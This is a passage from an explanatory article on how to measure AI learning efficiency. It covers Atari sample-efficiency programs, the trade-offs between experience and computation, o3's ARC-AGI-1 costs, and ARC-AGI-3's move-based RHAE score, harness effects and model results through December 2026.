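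The range of tasks AdA can learn also depends on its training. One of the hand-made tasks requires a player to use one object as a tool to move another. People could solve it but AdA could not, and such situations are extremely rare in its training tasks. AdA also solved some tasks that people could not, probably because they demanded precise control. The people had not grown up in XLand, whereas AdA had trained only there, so matching their speed shows that it has good priors for XLand. We would have to test both in a very different world, new to each, to learn much about how its learning ability compares with theirs.

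### Learning from the prompt

Language models adapt in a similar way, though nobody set up the inner loop by hand. Pretraining teaches a model to predict the next word across a very large body of text. A user can then put a few worked examples in the prompt, and the model will continue the pattern without any change to its weights, which is called in-context learning. Prediction plausibly produces this ability because documents often introduce something near the start, such as an invented name or a piece of notation, and use it later, so a model predicts the end better if it can learn from the beginning. Hoppmann and Scholz say that large models increasingly show abilities that researchers once had to engineer through special training. Bauer and colleagues found a parallel in AdA, which did better after seeing a demonstration through its own camera during its first attempt, although its training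 had included no such demonstrations.

By the first counting rule, in-context learning is very efficient, since three examples can be enough. If a model gets three English words with their French translations and then a fourth word to translate, the examples only show it which of its existing skills to use. If the pairs instead follow a newly invented rule, the model has to work the rule out, but the sample count is still three. To measure learning, the tester needs a task that was absent from pretraining. This is hard to guarantee with trillions of words of text, and some models may have seen the ARC puzzles there. Hoppmann and Scholz also warn that without precise definitions and measures it is difficult to tell how far these abilities are genuine meta-learning.

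One response is to limit earlier experience rather than argue about how to count it. The BabyLM challenge, a competition for language researchers, caps a model's training text at 100 million words, with a stricter track at 10 million. A child who encounters a little over 20,000 words a day reaches roughly 100 million by the early teens. A model pretrained on a trillion words has had 10,000 times as much. With the text capped, a better score has to come from a better learner or a better choice of text.

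Capping training text at 100 million words makes models easier to compare with one another than with children. A child also learns from sights, sounds and people who respond, none of which the word count includes, and starts with whatever evolution supplied. Designers can train a model on the same words as many times as their computing budget allows.

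## Experience traded for computation, time and money

Limiting a learner's experience does not limit its computation, which uses time, electricity and money. A learner can often manage with less experience by using more of these. A program that reaches a given score after two hours of play is more sample-efficient than one that needs four, even if it used 50 times as much computation.

### How computation replaces experience

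The simplest way to replace experience with computation is to train on the same recordings more often. BBF scored above 100% of the human level at its full replay ratio of 8 updates per decision, but 84% when Feigenbaum and colleagues reran it at a ratio of 2, so the extra computation added at least 16 points from the same two hours of play. More play also raises the score. Schwarzer and colleagues found that at a ratio of 2, BBF needed a million decisions to match the performance Rainbow reaches after 20 million.

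Another method is to practise in a learned simulator. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* tested how well this practice replaces the real game by training new players entirely inside the finished simulators of several programs, then having them play the real games. With DreamerV3's simulator, the new player did worse than DreamerV3 itself at 23 of the 26 games. At Boxing it lost by a point on average, while DreamerV3 won by 83. With the simulator from STORM, a similar program, the new player did worse at all 26 games and scored zero at 13 of them. Each result comes from a single training run, but the pattern is too consistent to be luck.

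So a program can play well after practising in a simulator that is a poor copy of the game. The paper suggests this is because the simulator mainly produces variations on the program's recent real play, and new recordings keep correcting it. If so, imagined practice is closer to replaying old data than to gaining new experience. The evidence is mixed. When the researchers stopped updating the simulator partway through training, DreamerV3 got worse but another program, Simulus, did not.

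A program can also search through possible moves before choosing one, as EfficientZero does. It makes only 1.2 updates per decision, but each update covers eight times as many recorded moves as one of BBF's. EfficientZero therefore reuses its data about as much as BBF does, and the search takes additional computation. Search uses computation on every move for as long as the program is in use, whereas replay and imagined practice use none after training ends.

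Extra computation does not always help. Robine, Höftmann and Harmeling (*Simple, Good, Fast*, 2025) trained their simulator-based program, SGF, four times as much on the same play, and its scores fell on all five games they tried. Feigenbaum and colleagues tried an enlarged BBF network that used 14 times the computation and still scored lower than the original. Their five-network MeanQ-BBF gained 12 points, but its computation grows faster than the number of networks. Each network learns from the average estimate of all five, so an update takes 25 calculations, compared with one for BBF.

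### What the Atari programs cost

Robine and colleagues also estimated how long seven programs take to train on one game with a single V100, a graphics processor that Nvidia released in 2017. The table lists these times with the programs' scores. The mean scores for SimPLe and TWM come from *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), and SimPLe's median from the earlier table of Atari results. Every program had 111 minutes of play.

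| Program | Hours of computing | Hours of computing per hour of play | Mean score | Median score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SPR | 2.3 | 1.2 | 62% | 40% |
| SGF | 3 | 1.6 | 88% | 15% |
| DreamerV3 | 12 | 6.5 | 112% | 49% |
| TWM | 20 | 11 | 96% | – |
| EfficientZero | 29 | 16 | 194% | 109% |
| IRIS | 168 | 91 | 105% | 29% |
| SimPLe | 240 | 130 | 33% | 14% |

Across different designs, more computation does not reliably give a better score. SimPLe, the oldest program, is the slowest and has the lowest score. IRIS takes a week and has a lower mean score than DreamerV3, which takes half a day. But no other program beats SPR, SGF, DreamerV3 or EfficientZero on both speed and mean score, and among these four a higher mean takes more time. The same trade-off holds for the median, except that SPR is both faster and better than SGF.

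Later designs can also train much faster. *Efficient World Models with Context-Aware Tokenization* (2024) describes a successor to IRIS that scores higher and trains in 26 hours, a fivefold speed-up.

The hours are rough estimates. Robine and colleagues assumed that an older processor, the P100, is half as fast as a V100 and that a newer one, the A100, is twice as fast. *Transformer-based World Models Are Happy With 100k Interactions* (2023), which introduced TWM, reports 23.3 hours on a P100, which by this rule would be about 12 hours on a V100, not 20. Counting graphics processors also leaves out other hardware. According to Schwarzer and colleagues, EfficientZero's training used about 512 ordinary processor cores alongside four graphics processors, while BBF's used one core and half an A100 for 10 hours.

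*Diffusion for World Modeling* (2024) describes DIAMOND, a program with an unusually detailed simulator. Each training run took 2.9 days on an RTX 4090 graphics card. Training DIAMOND five times on each of the 26 games took just over a year of computing and used about 10 days of play.

Developers can also use more experience to shorten training. *Fast and Data-Efficient Training of Rainbow* (2021) describes a version of Rainbow trained on 10 million transitions per game, up to 100 times as much experience as Atari 100k allows. It took 7.5 hours on one graphics card, reached a median of 206% and beat the human tester at 39 of 53 games. When extra play is quick to generate, as in a simulator, this is a better trade than EfficientZero's 29 hours for a median of 109%. It would be a much worse trade on a robot, where an hour of practice takes an hour of real time.

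### Thinking longer about the same examples

Reasoning models, which are language models that write out long chains of working before answering, use extra computation in place of experience when they answer a question. The best-documented early case is OpenAI's o3. In December 2024, ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reported tests of a preview version on 100 non-public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. The model ran at two levels of computation, with the same few worked examples for each puzzle both times.

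| | Lower computation | Higher computation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attempts sampled per puzzle | 6 | 1,024 |
| Text processed per puzzle, in tokens (short pieces of text) | 335,000 | 57 million |
| Minutes per puzzle | 1.3 | 13.8 |
| Cost per puzzle | $27 | $4,560 |
| Puzzles solved | 75.7% | 87.5% |

Computation rose 172-fold and the score rose 11.8 points, or about 1.6 points for each doubling. Each additional puzzle solved cost roughly $38,000. ARC Prize limited each entry on its public leaderboard to $10,000 in total spending, so only the lower setting qualified.

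A measure that counts only examples would treat the two runs as equally efficient learners with different scores. Given what o3 already knew, the examples must have contained enough information to solve at least 87.5% of the puzzles, and the cheaper run failed to extract some of it. OpenAI did not reveal how o3 used its attempts. ARC Prize guessed that o3 searches through many possible chains of reasoning while another model judges which are promising.

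Other factors besides computation mattered here too. ARC Prize says that no amount of extra computing would have brought GPT-4, an earlier OpenAI model, to these scores. A large combination of cheap competition programs reached 81% on a different hidden set of puzzles. OpenAI had also trained the preview on 75% of the public training puzzles, and ARC Prize could not tell how much that helped.

Computation rose 172-fold but waiting time only about 11-fold, presumably because many attempts can run at once. The dollar cost is the least stable measure. The preview had no official price, so ARC Prize used the prices of other OpenAI models and changed its choice twice in 2025, although the runs had not changed.

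### Games that wait for the player

o3 gave better answers when it took longer, and the puzzle stayed the same whether it worked for one minute or 14. Most video games continue while the player thinks, so testers who want to include slow models often pause the game for them.

*AI GAMESTORE* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2026) uses 100 games based on popular titles from Apple's App Store and the PC game store Steam. The researchers picked highly rated games that a person could play within a few minutes. A language model wrote a simplified version of each from a description, and the researchers played it and asked for corrections, which took about half an hour per game. They keep 90 of the games private to make it harder for AI developers to prepare for them.

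The researchers recruited 106 people online, and each played 10 of the games for 120 seconds each. Each game had about 11 players, and the median player's score counts as 100%. Seven models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Alibaba played every game three times. After every second of play, the software connecting the model to the game paused it and sent the model the game's description, recent screenshots, the model's recent actions and its own notes. The model replied with its actions for the next second and updated notes. After 120 replies, it had played for two minutes, the same as the people.

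Given the same amount of play as the people, the best model scored 8.5% of the human median, and the differences among the top six models were not statistically significant. The models took 12 to 18 times as long as the people, typically 20 minutes or more per game. If the game had not paused for the models, one needing 10 seconds per reply could have given only about 12 replies in two minutes instead of 120.

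The 8.5% is a geometric mean, the hundredth root of the product of the scores, so low scores reduce it sharply. All the models scored below 1% on 30% to 40% of the games and mostly between 10% and 30% on the rest. The researchers counted any score below 1% as 1%. By this method, a model that scored 25% on 65 games and nothing on the other 35 would get 8.1%, but with a minimum of 0.1% it would get 3.6%. The total therefore depends heavily on how one counts complete failures, and it would be better to say that such a model scores 25% on about two-thirds of the games and fails at the rest.

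Limiting the comparison to games that demand little timing, such as puzzles, hardly changed the best models' scores, so slow reactions don't explain the gap. The models did worst at games that require memory, planning or working out unstated rules. In one puzzle about pouring coloured liquids between tubes, GPT-5.2 kept trying a pour that the game did not allow. People made the same mistake at first but soon stopped.

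These models were several generations old by December 2026, so the result is weak evidence about current ones. Ying and colleagues report only one newer run, which used Claude Opus 4.6 with Claude Code, Anthropic's software for running the model as an agent. It scored 12.5% on the 10 public games, against 5.9% for Claude Opus 4.5 in the standard set-up, and used about 1.6 times as many tokens. Both the model and the software changed, so the comparison cannot separate their effects. The uncertainty is also large with only 10 games, and the 95% range for Opus 4.5 was 2% to 17%.

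### Games that do not wait

John Carmack, who helped create the games Doom and Quake, objects to treating Atari as a board game that stands still until the program moves. In the *UpperBound 25 talk notes* (2025) from his AI company, Keen Technologies, he argues that this pause hides part of the problem. He says some of the newer data-efficient programs are orders of magnitude too slow to play in real time.

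Delay is another difficulty. A person takes more than 160 milliseconds to react, and any physical system takes time to see the screen and move the joystick. Carmack reports that most older programs without a simulator cope with delay fairly well, losing skill quickly at Breakout and more slowly at Ms. Pac-Man. Many newer programs fail badly because their models are built on the assumption that an action takes effect at once. Programmers could recover much of the performance by building the exact delay into the model, but he regards that as avoiding the problem.

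His company has built a test that cannot pause. *Physical Atari* (Javed, Modayil and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that moves an ordinary Atari joystick while a camera watches the game on a small screen. Coded markers beside the picture show the program when it has scored. The system costs under $1,000 and takes about 165 milliseconds to respond, not counting the time the program needs to choose an action.

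The program sends each action immediately after choosing it and learns in the gap before the next frame. This limits it to about 27,000 learning updates per hour of play, compared with about 430,000 for BBF. BBF's full training takes several times as long as the play it learns from, so it could not keep up with a game that never stopped. A reduced version of BBF comes close to keeping up, taking an hour on half an A100 to learn from 44 minutes of play.

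Javed and colleagues had the program learn six games for five and a half hours each, about three times the Atari 100k budget, and repeated each game at least four times. It improved at all six, and the robot ran for nearly 145 hours without human help. They report average reward rather than human-normalised scores, so the results do not show how close the program came to human performance.

They also moved the trained programs to a second robot built to the same design. The programs did worse at all six games. In Pong, the paddle moved the right way but kept narrowly missing the ball. In the two games where the researchers let the programs keep learning on the new robot, performance improved. A person also has to adjust to a different joystick, but a simulated benchmark never tests this because its joystick is always the same.

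Extra hardware can sometimes make up for slow computation, saving time rather than reducing the amount of experience needed. *Real-time Reinforcement Learning*, from the Montreal research institute Mila, describes running a large model so that its calculations overlap, with each starting before the last has finished. Actions then arrive steadily even if each takes a long time to compute. Every action is still based on an old observation, so the method also uses shortcuts inside the network to reduce the delay.

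### What a person costs

People use very little energy to learn. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, which comes to 37 watt-hours over the 111 minutes of an Atari 100k run. A V100 draws up to 300 watts, so EfficientZero's 29 hours could take nearly 9,000 watt-hours, more than 200 times as much as the brain. Counting the whole body at roughly 100 watts lowers the ratio to about 50. These figures leave out the energy spent on earlier learning, which for a person includes childhood.

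The comparison can go the other way when measured in money. At 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, EfficientZero's electricity would cost about $1.30, although buying or renting the processor costs much more. ARC Prize paid people about $5 per puzzle for their time, and the energy they used cost only a few cents. By that measure, o3 cost about five times as much as a person at its lower setting and about 900 times as much at its higher one.

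The cost of training a program can be spread over all its copies, whereas an employer has to pay to train each new worker. But the computation a program uses to solve a problem costs money each time. Running o3 on a puzzle cost $27, and the next puzzle would cost about as much again.

### One resource or the whole curve

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview 30 Day Learnings* argues for singling out one resource, interactions with the environment. It defines intelligence as the rate at which a system converts information from its environment into behaviour, and sums this up as "Intelligence is efficiency." On this view, the number of interactions describes the learner, while computation is a practical matter that engineers will make cheaper.

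There is a good argument for measuring learning speed by experience, because an experience count does not depend on hardware. 100,000 decisions were the same amount of experience in 2019 as in 2026, whereas DIAMOND took 2.9 days on one graphics card and about six days on an older one. Prices change even faster, as ARC Prize found with o3. Spending more money also cannot speed up experience with a patient or a robot.

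A score that counts only experience ignores every other resource, so developers will use more of those resources to raise it. MeanQ-BBF gained 12 points and o3 gained 11.8 from the same experience as before, and a reader who saw only the scores might conclude that the learning method had improved by that much. Dividing performance by computation as well, as Goertzel's formula does, would not fix this, because it can rank a weak program first if the program uses very little computation.

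Reporting the whole trade-off lets readers apply their own prices. Suppose program A needs 2 hours of play and 30 hours of computing to reach a certain score, program B needs 200 hours of play and 8 hours of computing, and an hour of computing costs $1. If play is free, A costs $30 and B costs $8. If someone earning $20 an hour has to supervise the play, A costs $70 and B costs $4,008. The two cost the same when an hour of play costs about 11 cents. Which program is more efficient therefore depends on the price of play, and a single efficiency score would rest on an unstated price.

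The drawback is that each point on such a curve needs its own set of training runs, and the curves for different learners may cross, leaving no overall winner. A compromise that needs fewer runs is to fix the experience, report the score at two or more levels of computation, and state whether the task paused while the learner computed. ARC Prize did most of this for o3 and has since required reported results to include efficiency, using cost as a first approximation. Experience should remain the main quantity for judging how well a system learns, since computation can only help a learner use the information it has. The level of computation should be treated as a condition of the test, like prior knowledge.

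Accounting for computation works better for comparing programs with each other than with people. A tester can give people a minute or an hour per puzzle and see how much the extra time helps, but cannot measure their thinking in tokens or processor hours. Ying and colleagues gave people and models the same two minutes of play, but left open how to equalize the computation each used.

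## ARC-AGI-3 and the counting of actions

In March 2026, ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of 135 new turn-based video games that come without instructions. A player's score depends on how many moves they need to finish each game the first time they play it. ARC Prize holds that interactions with the environment are the resource worth counting.

The foundation's launch paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes the design. The screen is a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. On each turn the player presses one of up to five keys, clicks a cell or undoes the last move. Nothing changes between turns, so an AI can think before each move, as it could in AI GameStore's paused games. The player has to work out both the rules and what counts as winning. The first level is easy enough to serve as a wordless tutorial, and later levels combine what the earlier ones introduced.

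Chollet's puzzles assume only "core knowledge", and the designers tried to hold the games to the same standard. They left out letters, numbers, recognisable objects such as keys and flowers, and conventions such as green for "go". They also ran random players for up to a million moves to check that they could not beat any level after the tutorial by luck.

To keep the games different, the designers asked whether one program could play two of them while being at least 50% shorter than two separate programs combined. If it could, the games were probably too alike. This filter is weak because a program that plays both games must be at least as long as the shortest program for either one. It can therefore never save more than half the combined length of the shortest separate programs, so only near-copies would fail, and games that pass may still have a lot in common.

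Anyone can play 25 of the games. ARC Prize uses another 55, the semi-private set, to test companies' models over the internet, so those companies' servers receive the games. The last 55 are fully private, and ARC Prize uses them for its annual competition, in which programs run offline. The private games are harder than the public ones and deliberately different from them.

### From moves to a score

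The score is called Relative Human Action Efficiency, or RHAE. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* gives the current rules:

1. Count the moves the AI made on each level it completed. Reasoning and the use of tools such as a calculator do not count.
2. Divide the human baseline for that level by the AI's count, and square the result.
3. If the result is above 1.15, reduce it to 1.15. A level that the AI failed scores zero.
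4. Average the level scores, giving level 1 a weight of 1, level 2 a weight of 2 and so on.
5. If this average is higher than the completed levels' share of the total weight, reduce it to that share.
6. Average the results over all games.

Suppose a game has five levels with a human baseline of 10 moves each. An AI finishes the first four in 10, 8, 20 and 12 moves and fails the last.

| Level (and weight) | AI's moves | Ratio squared | Level score | Weight × score |
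| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 8 | 1.56 | 1.15 | 2.30 |
| 3 | 20 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 12 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 2.78 |
| 5 | failed | – | 0 | 0 |

The last column adds up to 6.83. Dividing this by the total weight of 15 gives a game score of 45.5%. The AI completed levels with a combined weight of 10, so step 5 would have capped its score at 66.7%, however well it had played them.

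The formula in the launch paper applies the 1.15 limit before squaring, which would give level 2 a score of 1.32 and the game a score of 47.8%. But the paper's text limits each level's score to 115%, which agrees with the scoring page.

The last level counts most toward the game score. The AI would have scored 78.9% on the game if it had finished that level in 10 moves, and 46.9% if it had taken 50, only 1.3 points more than if it had failed the level. Finishing slowly adds so little to the score that ARC Prize saves money by stopping a model once it has used five times the baseline number of moves on a level.

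The move count also combines the moves a player spends finding out how a level works with the moves it would need even if it already knew. Suppose the shortest solution to a level takes 8 moves. A person who takes 10 has spent 2 on exploration, and an AI that takes 20 has spent 12. The AI needed six times as much exploration, but the ratio of the totals is only two. On levels with long solutions, RHAE therefore understates how much more experience one player needed than another to understand the game. The designers estimate the fewest moves that can win each game and treat the gap between that number and the best first attempt as the moves spent on exploration, but they leave this gap out of the score.

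### The people behind the baseline

The baseline comes from tests of 458 members of the public in San Francisco, described in ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*. The launch paper reports 486 people, who tried 414 candidate games between them. A session lasted 90 minutes and paid about $130, plus $5 for each game the person finished. People got one attempt at each game, with a 30-minute limit, and half of all attempts ended within 7.4 minutes. A game entered the benchmark only if at least two people, usually out of about ten, finished it.

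The table shows how many people finished each of the public games, which have names like "bp35" so that the name gives nothing away.

| Share of players who finished | Games (finished / played) |
| --- | --- |
| Under 25% | bp35 (2/14), sp80 (2/12), g50t (3/14), su15 (3/13) |
| 25% to 39% | lp85 (15/54), ka59 (3/10), wa30 (5/14), dc22 (4/11), lf52 (4/11), s5i5 (4/11) |
| 40% to 50% | ft09 (4/10), sb26 (5/12), tn36 (6/14), re86 (5/11), ls20 (6/13), ar25 (5/10), cn04 (6/12), sk48 (7/14), tr87 (6/12) |
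| Over 50% | vc33 (6/10), m0r0 (7/11), sc25 (10/15), tu93 (9/13), cd82 (8/11), r11l (10/10) |

Of the 342 attempts, 145 (42%) reached the end of the game. ARC Prize's claim that humans can solve 100% of the games means that it found at least two people who could solve each one. A typical person fails more than half of the public games, and the private ones are harder.

The human baseline for each level is the median number of moves among the people who completed it, or the higher of the two middle counts if an even number of people did. People who got stuck are left out, so the "median human" on a late level is the median of only those players good enough to complete it. For example, only two of the 14 players finished the game bp35, so the baseline for its last level is the slower player's move count.

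A score of 100% is well above what most people would get. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) uses the foundation's records of human play to estimate that the average tester scored 48%.

The baseline was originally even stricter. It was the second-best player's action count, and no level could score more than 100%. ARC Prize changed both rules after nearly a million submissions of results on the public games. The tight baseline rewarded luck, because in at least one level an early choice that the player had no way of judging could put the shortest route out of reach. The cap meant that a player who fell short of the baseline on one level could not reach 100%, even after beating it by a wide margin on every other level.

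Suppose the second-best player finished a level in 7 moves and the median player in 10. An AI that took 10 moves would have scored 49% on that level under the old rule and would score 100% now. In practice, the changes raised scores by only about half a percentage point, according to the foundation.

### What the score rewards

Squaring the ratios makes an AI's play look worse than it was. Without squaring, the AI would have scored 54.2% on the example game instead of 45.5%. An AI that finished every level of every game in three times the baseline number of moves would score 11%, and most people who saw that score would assume it had failed most of the games.

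The *ARC-AGI-3* paper argues for squaring because a player who needs twice as many moves as a person would get 50% under plain ratios, which makes it hard to tell near-human play from wasteful play. Separating the two is a reasonable aim, but squaring can also change which of two systems scores higher. Suppose program X finishes half of the games in exactly the baseline number of moves and makes no progress in the others, while program Y finishes all of them in 1.5 times the baseline. X scores 50% under both methods, but Y scores 67% under plain ratios and 44% under RHAE. Someone who wants to know which program is more general would probably choose Y.

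The human action counts may also be higher than they needed to be. Testers earned $5 for finishing a game, however many moves they took, and had a limited time to play as many games as they could. Trying a key to see what happens is often quicker than thinking about it. The paper mentions that some players restarted a level to solve it more efficiently, but testers would probably have used fewer moves if they had been charged for each one.

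Computation does not affect the score. The designers acknowledge that a player also uses time and computing power and runs risks, but say they made an "opinionated decision" to count only moves. Their main reason is that moves mean the same thing for a person and a program. They also think that a player who makes few moves uses little data and is exposed to little danger, which is true in these games. A program can still use a lot of computation to make a few moves, so the foundation's leaderboard shows the cost of each run next to its score.

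### Memory and the July scores

When ARC-AGI-3 launched, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50% on the semi-private games. Google's, OpenAI's and xAI's models scored between 0.10% and 0.40%. Two newer models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, also scored below 1% when the ARC Prize Foundation analysed 160 of their games, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*. In July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8%.

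OpenAI found that puzzling, since the same model had proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem in mathematics, and had beaten Pokémon FireRed. Its engineers examined the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games. After each move, the harness discarded the model's hidden reasoning and kept only the moves and short visible notes. It also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. A screen takes up at least 4,096 characters, one per cell, so the model could look back at no more than about 42 screens, while the sixth level of one public game takes people about 50 moves.

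OpenAI then ran GPT-5.6 Sol on the public games with two settings that it uses in its own products. One keeps the hidden reasoning from move to move. The other, called compaction, summarises the older part of a long conversation instead of deleting it. The score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text. It also finished all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first. OpenAI reports only the combined effect, so it isn't clear how much each setting contributed.

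The model itself had not changed. The low score had partly measured how well GPT-5.6 Sol could relearn a game on every turn from an incomplete record, which the human testers never had to do.

The foundation gives every model the same short prompt and no tools because it wants to measure the model's intelligence, not the ingenuity of the people who write software for it. Before the launch, it hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games, then tested the harnesses on games the researchers hadn't seen. With a harness from Duke University, Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on a version of tr87 but stayed at 0% on bp35. The foundation also published a program that scores 100% on all the public games by replaying human moves, to show that a high score on them proves very little.

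*Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, shows how far a harness can raise a score without any change to the model. Their software has the model write the game's rules as a program, test the program against everything that has happened so far, and plan inside it. EMPA's designers built something similar by hand, but here the model writes the rules itself. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 95.35% on the public games. But when a game scored below 80, the researchers ran it again with more reasoning and kept the better result. The moves from the discarded attempt do not count toward the score, although a person would have learned from them. The human testers got only one attempt.

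### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports its results in two set-ups. The Standard harness lets the model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter uses the model developer's own memory features, which for Astra are those OpenAI had tested in July. ARC Prize ran Astra at six levels of reasoning effort, which control how much the model thinks before it answers.

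| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Adapter | Cost, Standard (rounded) | Cost, Adapter (rounded) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

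Extra reasoning helped Astra little when its memory was intact. It made a large difference without that memory, although the model did better with no reasoning than with a little. More reasoning also tended to make a run cheaper, probably because a model that understands a game needs fewer moves and therefore fewer calls.

The runs were still expensive. The 99.9% run averaged about $340 per game over 55 games, while the foundation paid its human testers about $13 per game they tried, before bonuses. RHAE does not penalize Astra for this cost.

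The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* objects to comparisons of Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, because the two figures come from different set-ups. It adds that Astra with the adapter and no reasoning beat Astra with the Standard harness and maximum reasoning by 34 points. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the 99.9% in its opening lines.

The objection to the comparison is correct, but the article's title goes too far, because the model and its memory both mattered. On the Standard harness alone, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7% in under two months. GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 38.3% even with retained reasoning and compaction, and that was on the easier public games.

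ARC Prize now publishes both figures, and which one to use depends on the comparison. The Standard harness is the same for every company, so it is better for ranking models. The adapter is better for comparing a model with people, because people also remember what they were thinking a move ago. Its features are general ones that OpenAI uses in ChatGPT and were not designed for these games, so they seem to fit the launch paper's rule, which aims to exclude preparation specific to ARC-AGI-3.

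The foundation also tested Astra with a harness that lets it write and run code. For a maze game with guards, Astra wrote separate programs for finding a route, fighting and predicting the patrols, and another to check its predictions against the screen. The foundation warns against comparing those runs with the human results, because the human testers had neither code nor a notepad.

### The results of December 2026

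Other companies caught up within weeks. The table compares the two set-ups where figures exist. The figures for Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, and for Gemini 4 Argon come from Faisal's report on the results the foundation released on 4 December.

| Model | Date (2026) | Standard | Provider Adapter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
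| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model to reach 100%, but Fable 5.2 leads on the Standard harness, so the ranking of the companies depends on the set-up. The adapter scores are in any case too close to 100% to separate the models. ARC Prize's *Results* lists one score per model without naming the harness. Its 97.7% for Fable 5.2 must come from the adapter, because the Standard harness gave 81.2%. It also lists a Standard harness score for GPT-5.6 and an adapter score for GPT-6, and a reader who compares the two will make the mistake that The Next Web complains about.

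Some systems on the list do well on the older puzzles but poorly on the games. Inkling 2 Small, which Thinking Machines released in November, solved 81.7% of ARC-AGI-2 but scored 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash got 78.1% and 5.81% in October. An ARC-AGI-2 puzzle presents all its examples at once, whereas an ARC-AGI-3 player has to decide what to try in order to learn. Some of the gap may also come from the harness, as it did for GPT-5.6 Sol.

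Programs in the competition on the fully private games have to run offline on limited hardware. Faisal reports that the team Tufa Labs won with 72.56%. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Milestone Prize #1* reports that the same team had won an interim prize in June with a small open model that plays by writing and running Python code. Frieder, whose entry scored 75.56 on the competition's public leaderboard, ran a language model on one graphics card for nine hours. The model tried short series of moves to test its ideas about a game, and recorded confirmed rules and rejected guesses in files it could reread. Its weights did not change while it played, so everything it learned about a game was in its context and files.

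ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Competition* offers $700,000 for the first eligible program to score 100%, and nobody has claimed it. Competitors' scores are lower than the AI companies' best, but in March the strongest models in the world scored below 1%, and nine months later a program running on one graphics card could score over 70%. This comparison slightly favors the competitors, because they built their programs for this benchmark, while the companies' March models had no special software.

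### What the designers expected

Before the launch, the designers predicted that AI would continue to use actions less efficiently than people, and that even an AI that solved a game would need many more moves than a person to explore it. Experience with simple programs supported this prediction. The winner of a 2025 trial competition scored 12.58% with a small neural network that learned which actions change the screen and then tried as many of them as it could.

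Astra was an exception to this pattern. ARC Prize found that with the adapter, at maximum effort, it used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels and about half as many on average. Brute-force programs still waste moves, but the foundation now thinks that leading models either fail to understand a game or play it about as efficiently as people once they understand it.

Counting moves adds less than the designers hoped if systems either fail a level or complete it at close to human efficiency, because RHAE then gives nearly the same score as a weighted count of completed levels. ARC Prize replies that a count of completed levels would not have shown how little experience Astra needed. The raw move counts do show this, but RHAE removes most of the difference. When Astra completes a level in half the baseline moves, the squared ratio is 4, and step 3 cuts it to 1.15. A system that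 needed a tenth of the baseline moves would get the same score, so RHAE cannot show whether models after Astra learn these games any faster.

### Earlier exposure to ARC data

Like any count that starts with the test, RHAE leaves out everything a model learned in training. This matters most if the training included the test's own kind of task. The foundation found a sign of such training when it tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think on ARC-AGI-2. The model received the puzzles as grids of digits, with a prompt that mentioned neither ARC nor any colours, but its reasoning included "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", the right colours for those digits in ARC's data.

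Nobody could work out that code from the digits alone, so the model must have met a good deal of ARC material in training, though not necessarily the private puzzles. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper suggests that a developer can have a model invent millions of similar puzzles and solve them, then check the answers automatically and train on the reasoning that worked. The designers believe that something like this has happened with the leading models, whether or not the developers intended it. A model trained this way needs little or no adaptation when a new puzzle arrives. Its ARC-AGI-2 score then reflects thorough practice on this type of puzzle, and the three or so examples in each puzzle are a tiny part of the experience behind its answer.

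The foundation tried to make ARC-AGI-3 harder to prepare for by publishing few games and making the private ones different. But a developer could apply the same method to games, by having a model write thousands of small grid games and learn to play them. The launch paper lists this as a form of overfitting that the official leaderboard will try to discount "to the extent possible". That seems difficult, because the foundation tests models through an interface that reveals nothing about their training. The foundation's account of Astra's games mentions no giveaway like Gemini's colour code.

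The semi-private games have also passed through the companies' servers every time the foundation has tested a model, though the foundation considers the risk of a leak small. The fully private games don't have this problem, and the programs that have played them offline also score far above the March models. But the designers prepared those programs for ARC-AGI-3, so the results are weak evidence of how well a model would do without preparation.

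### Why ARC Prize does not call it AGI

When ARC Prize published the human results, it presented the gap between people and AI on these games as proof that AGI had not arrived. By September that gap had closed, but ARC Prize still did not call Astra an AGI. It cited its statement at the launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI, and noted that the games have a narrow format, consistent rules and a definite end, unlike most of the real world.

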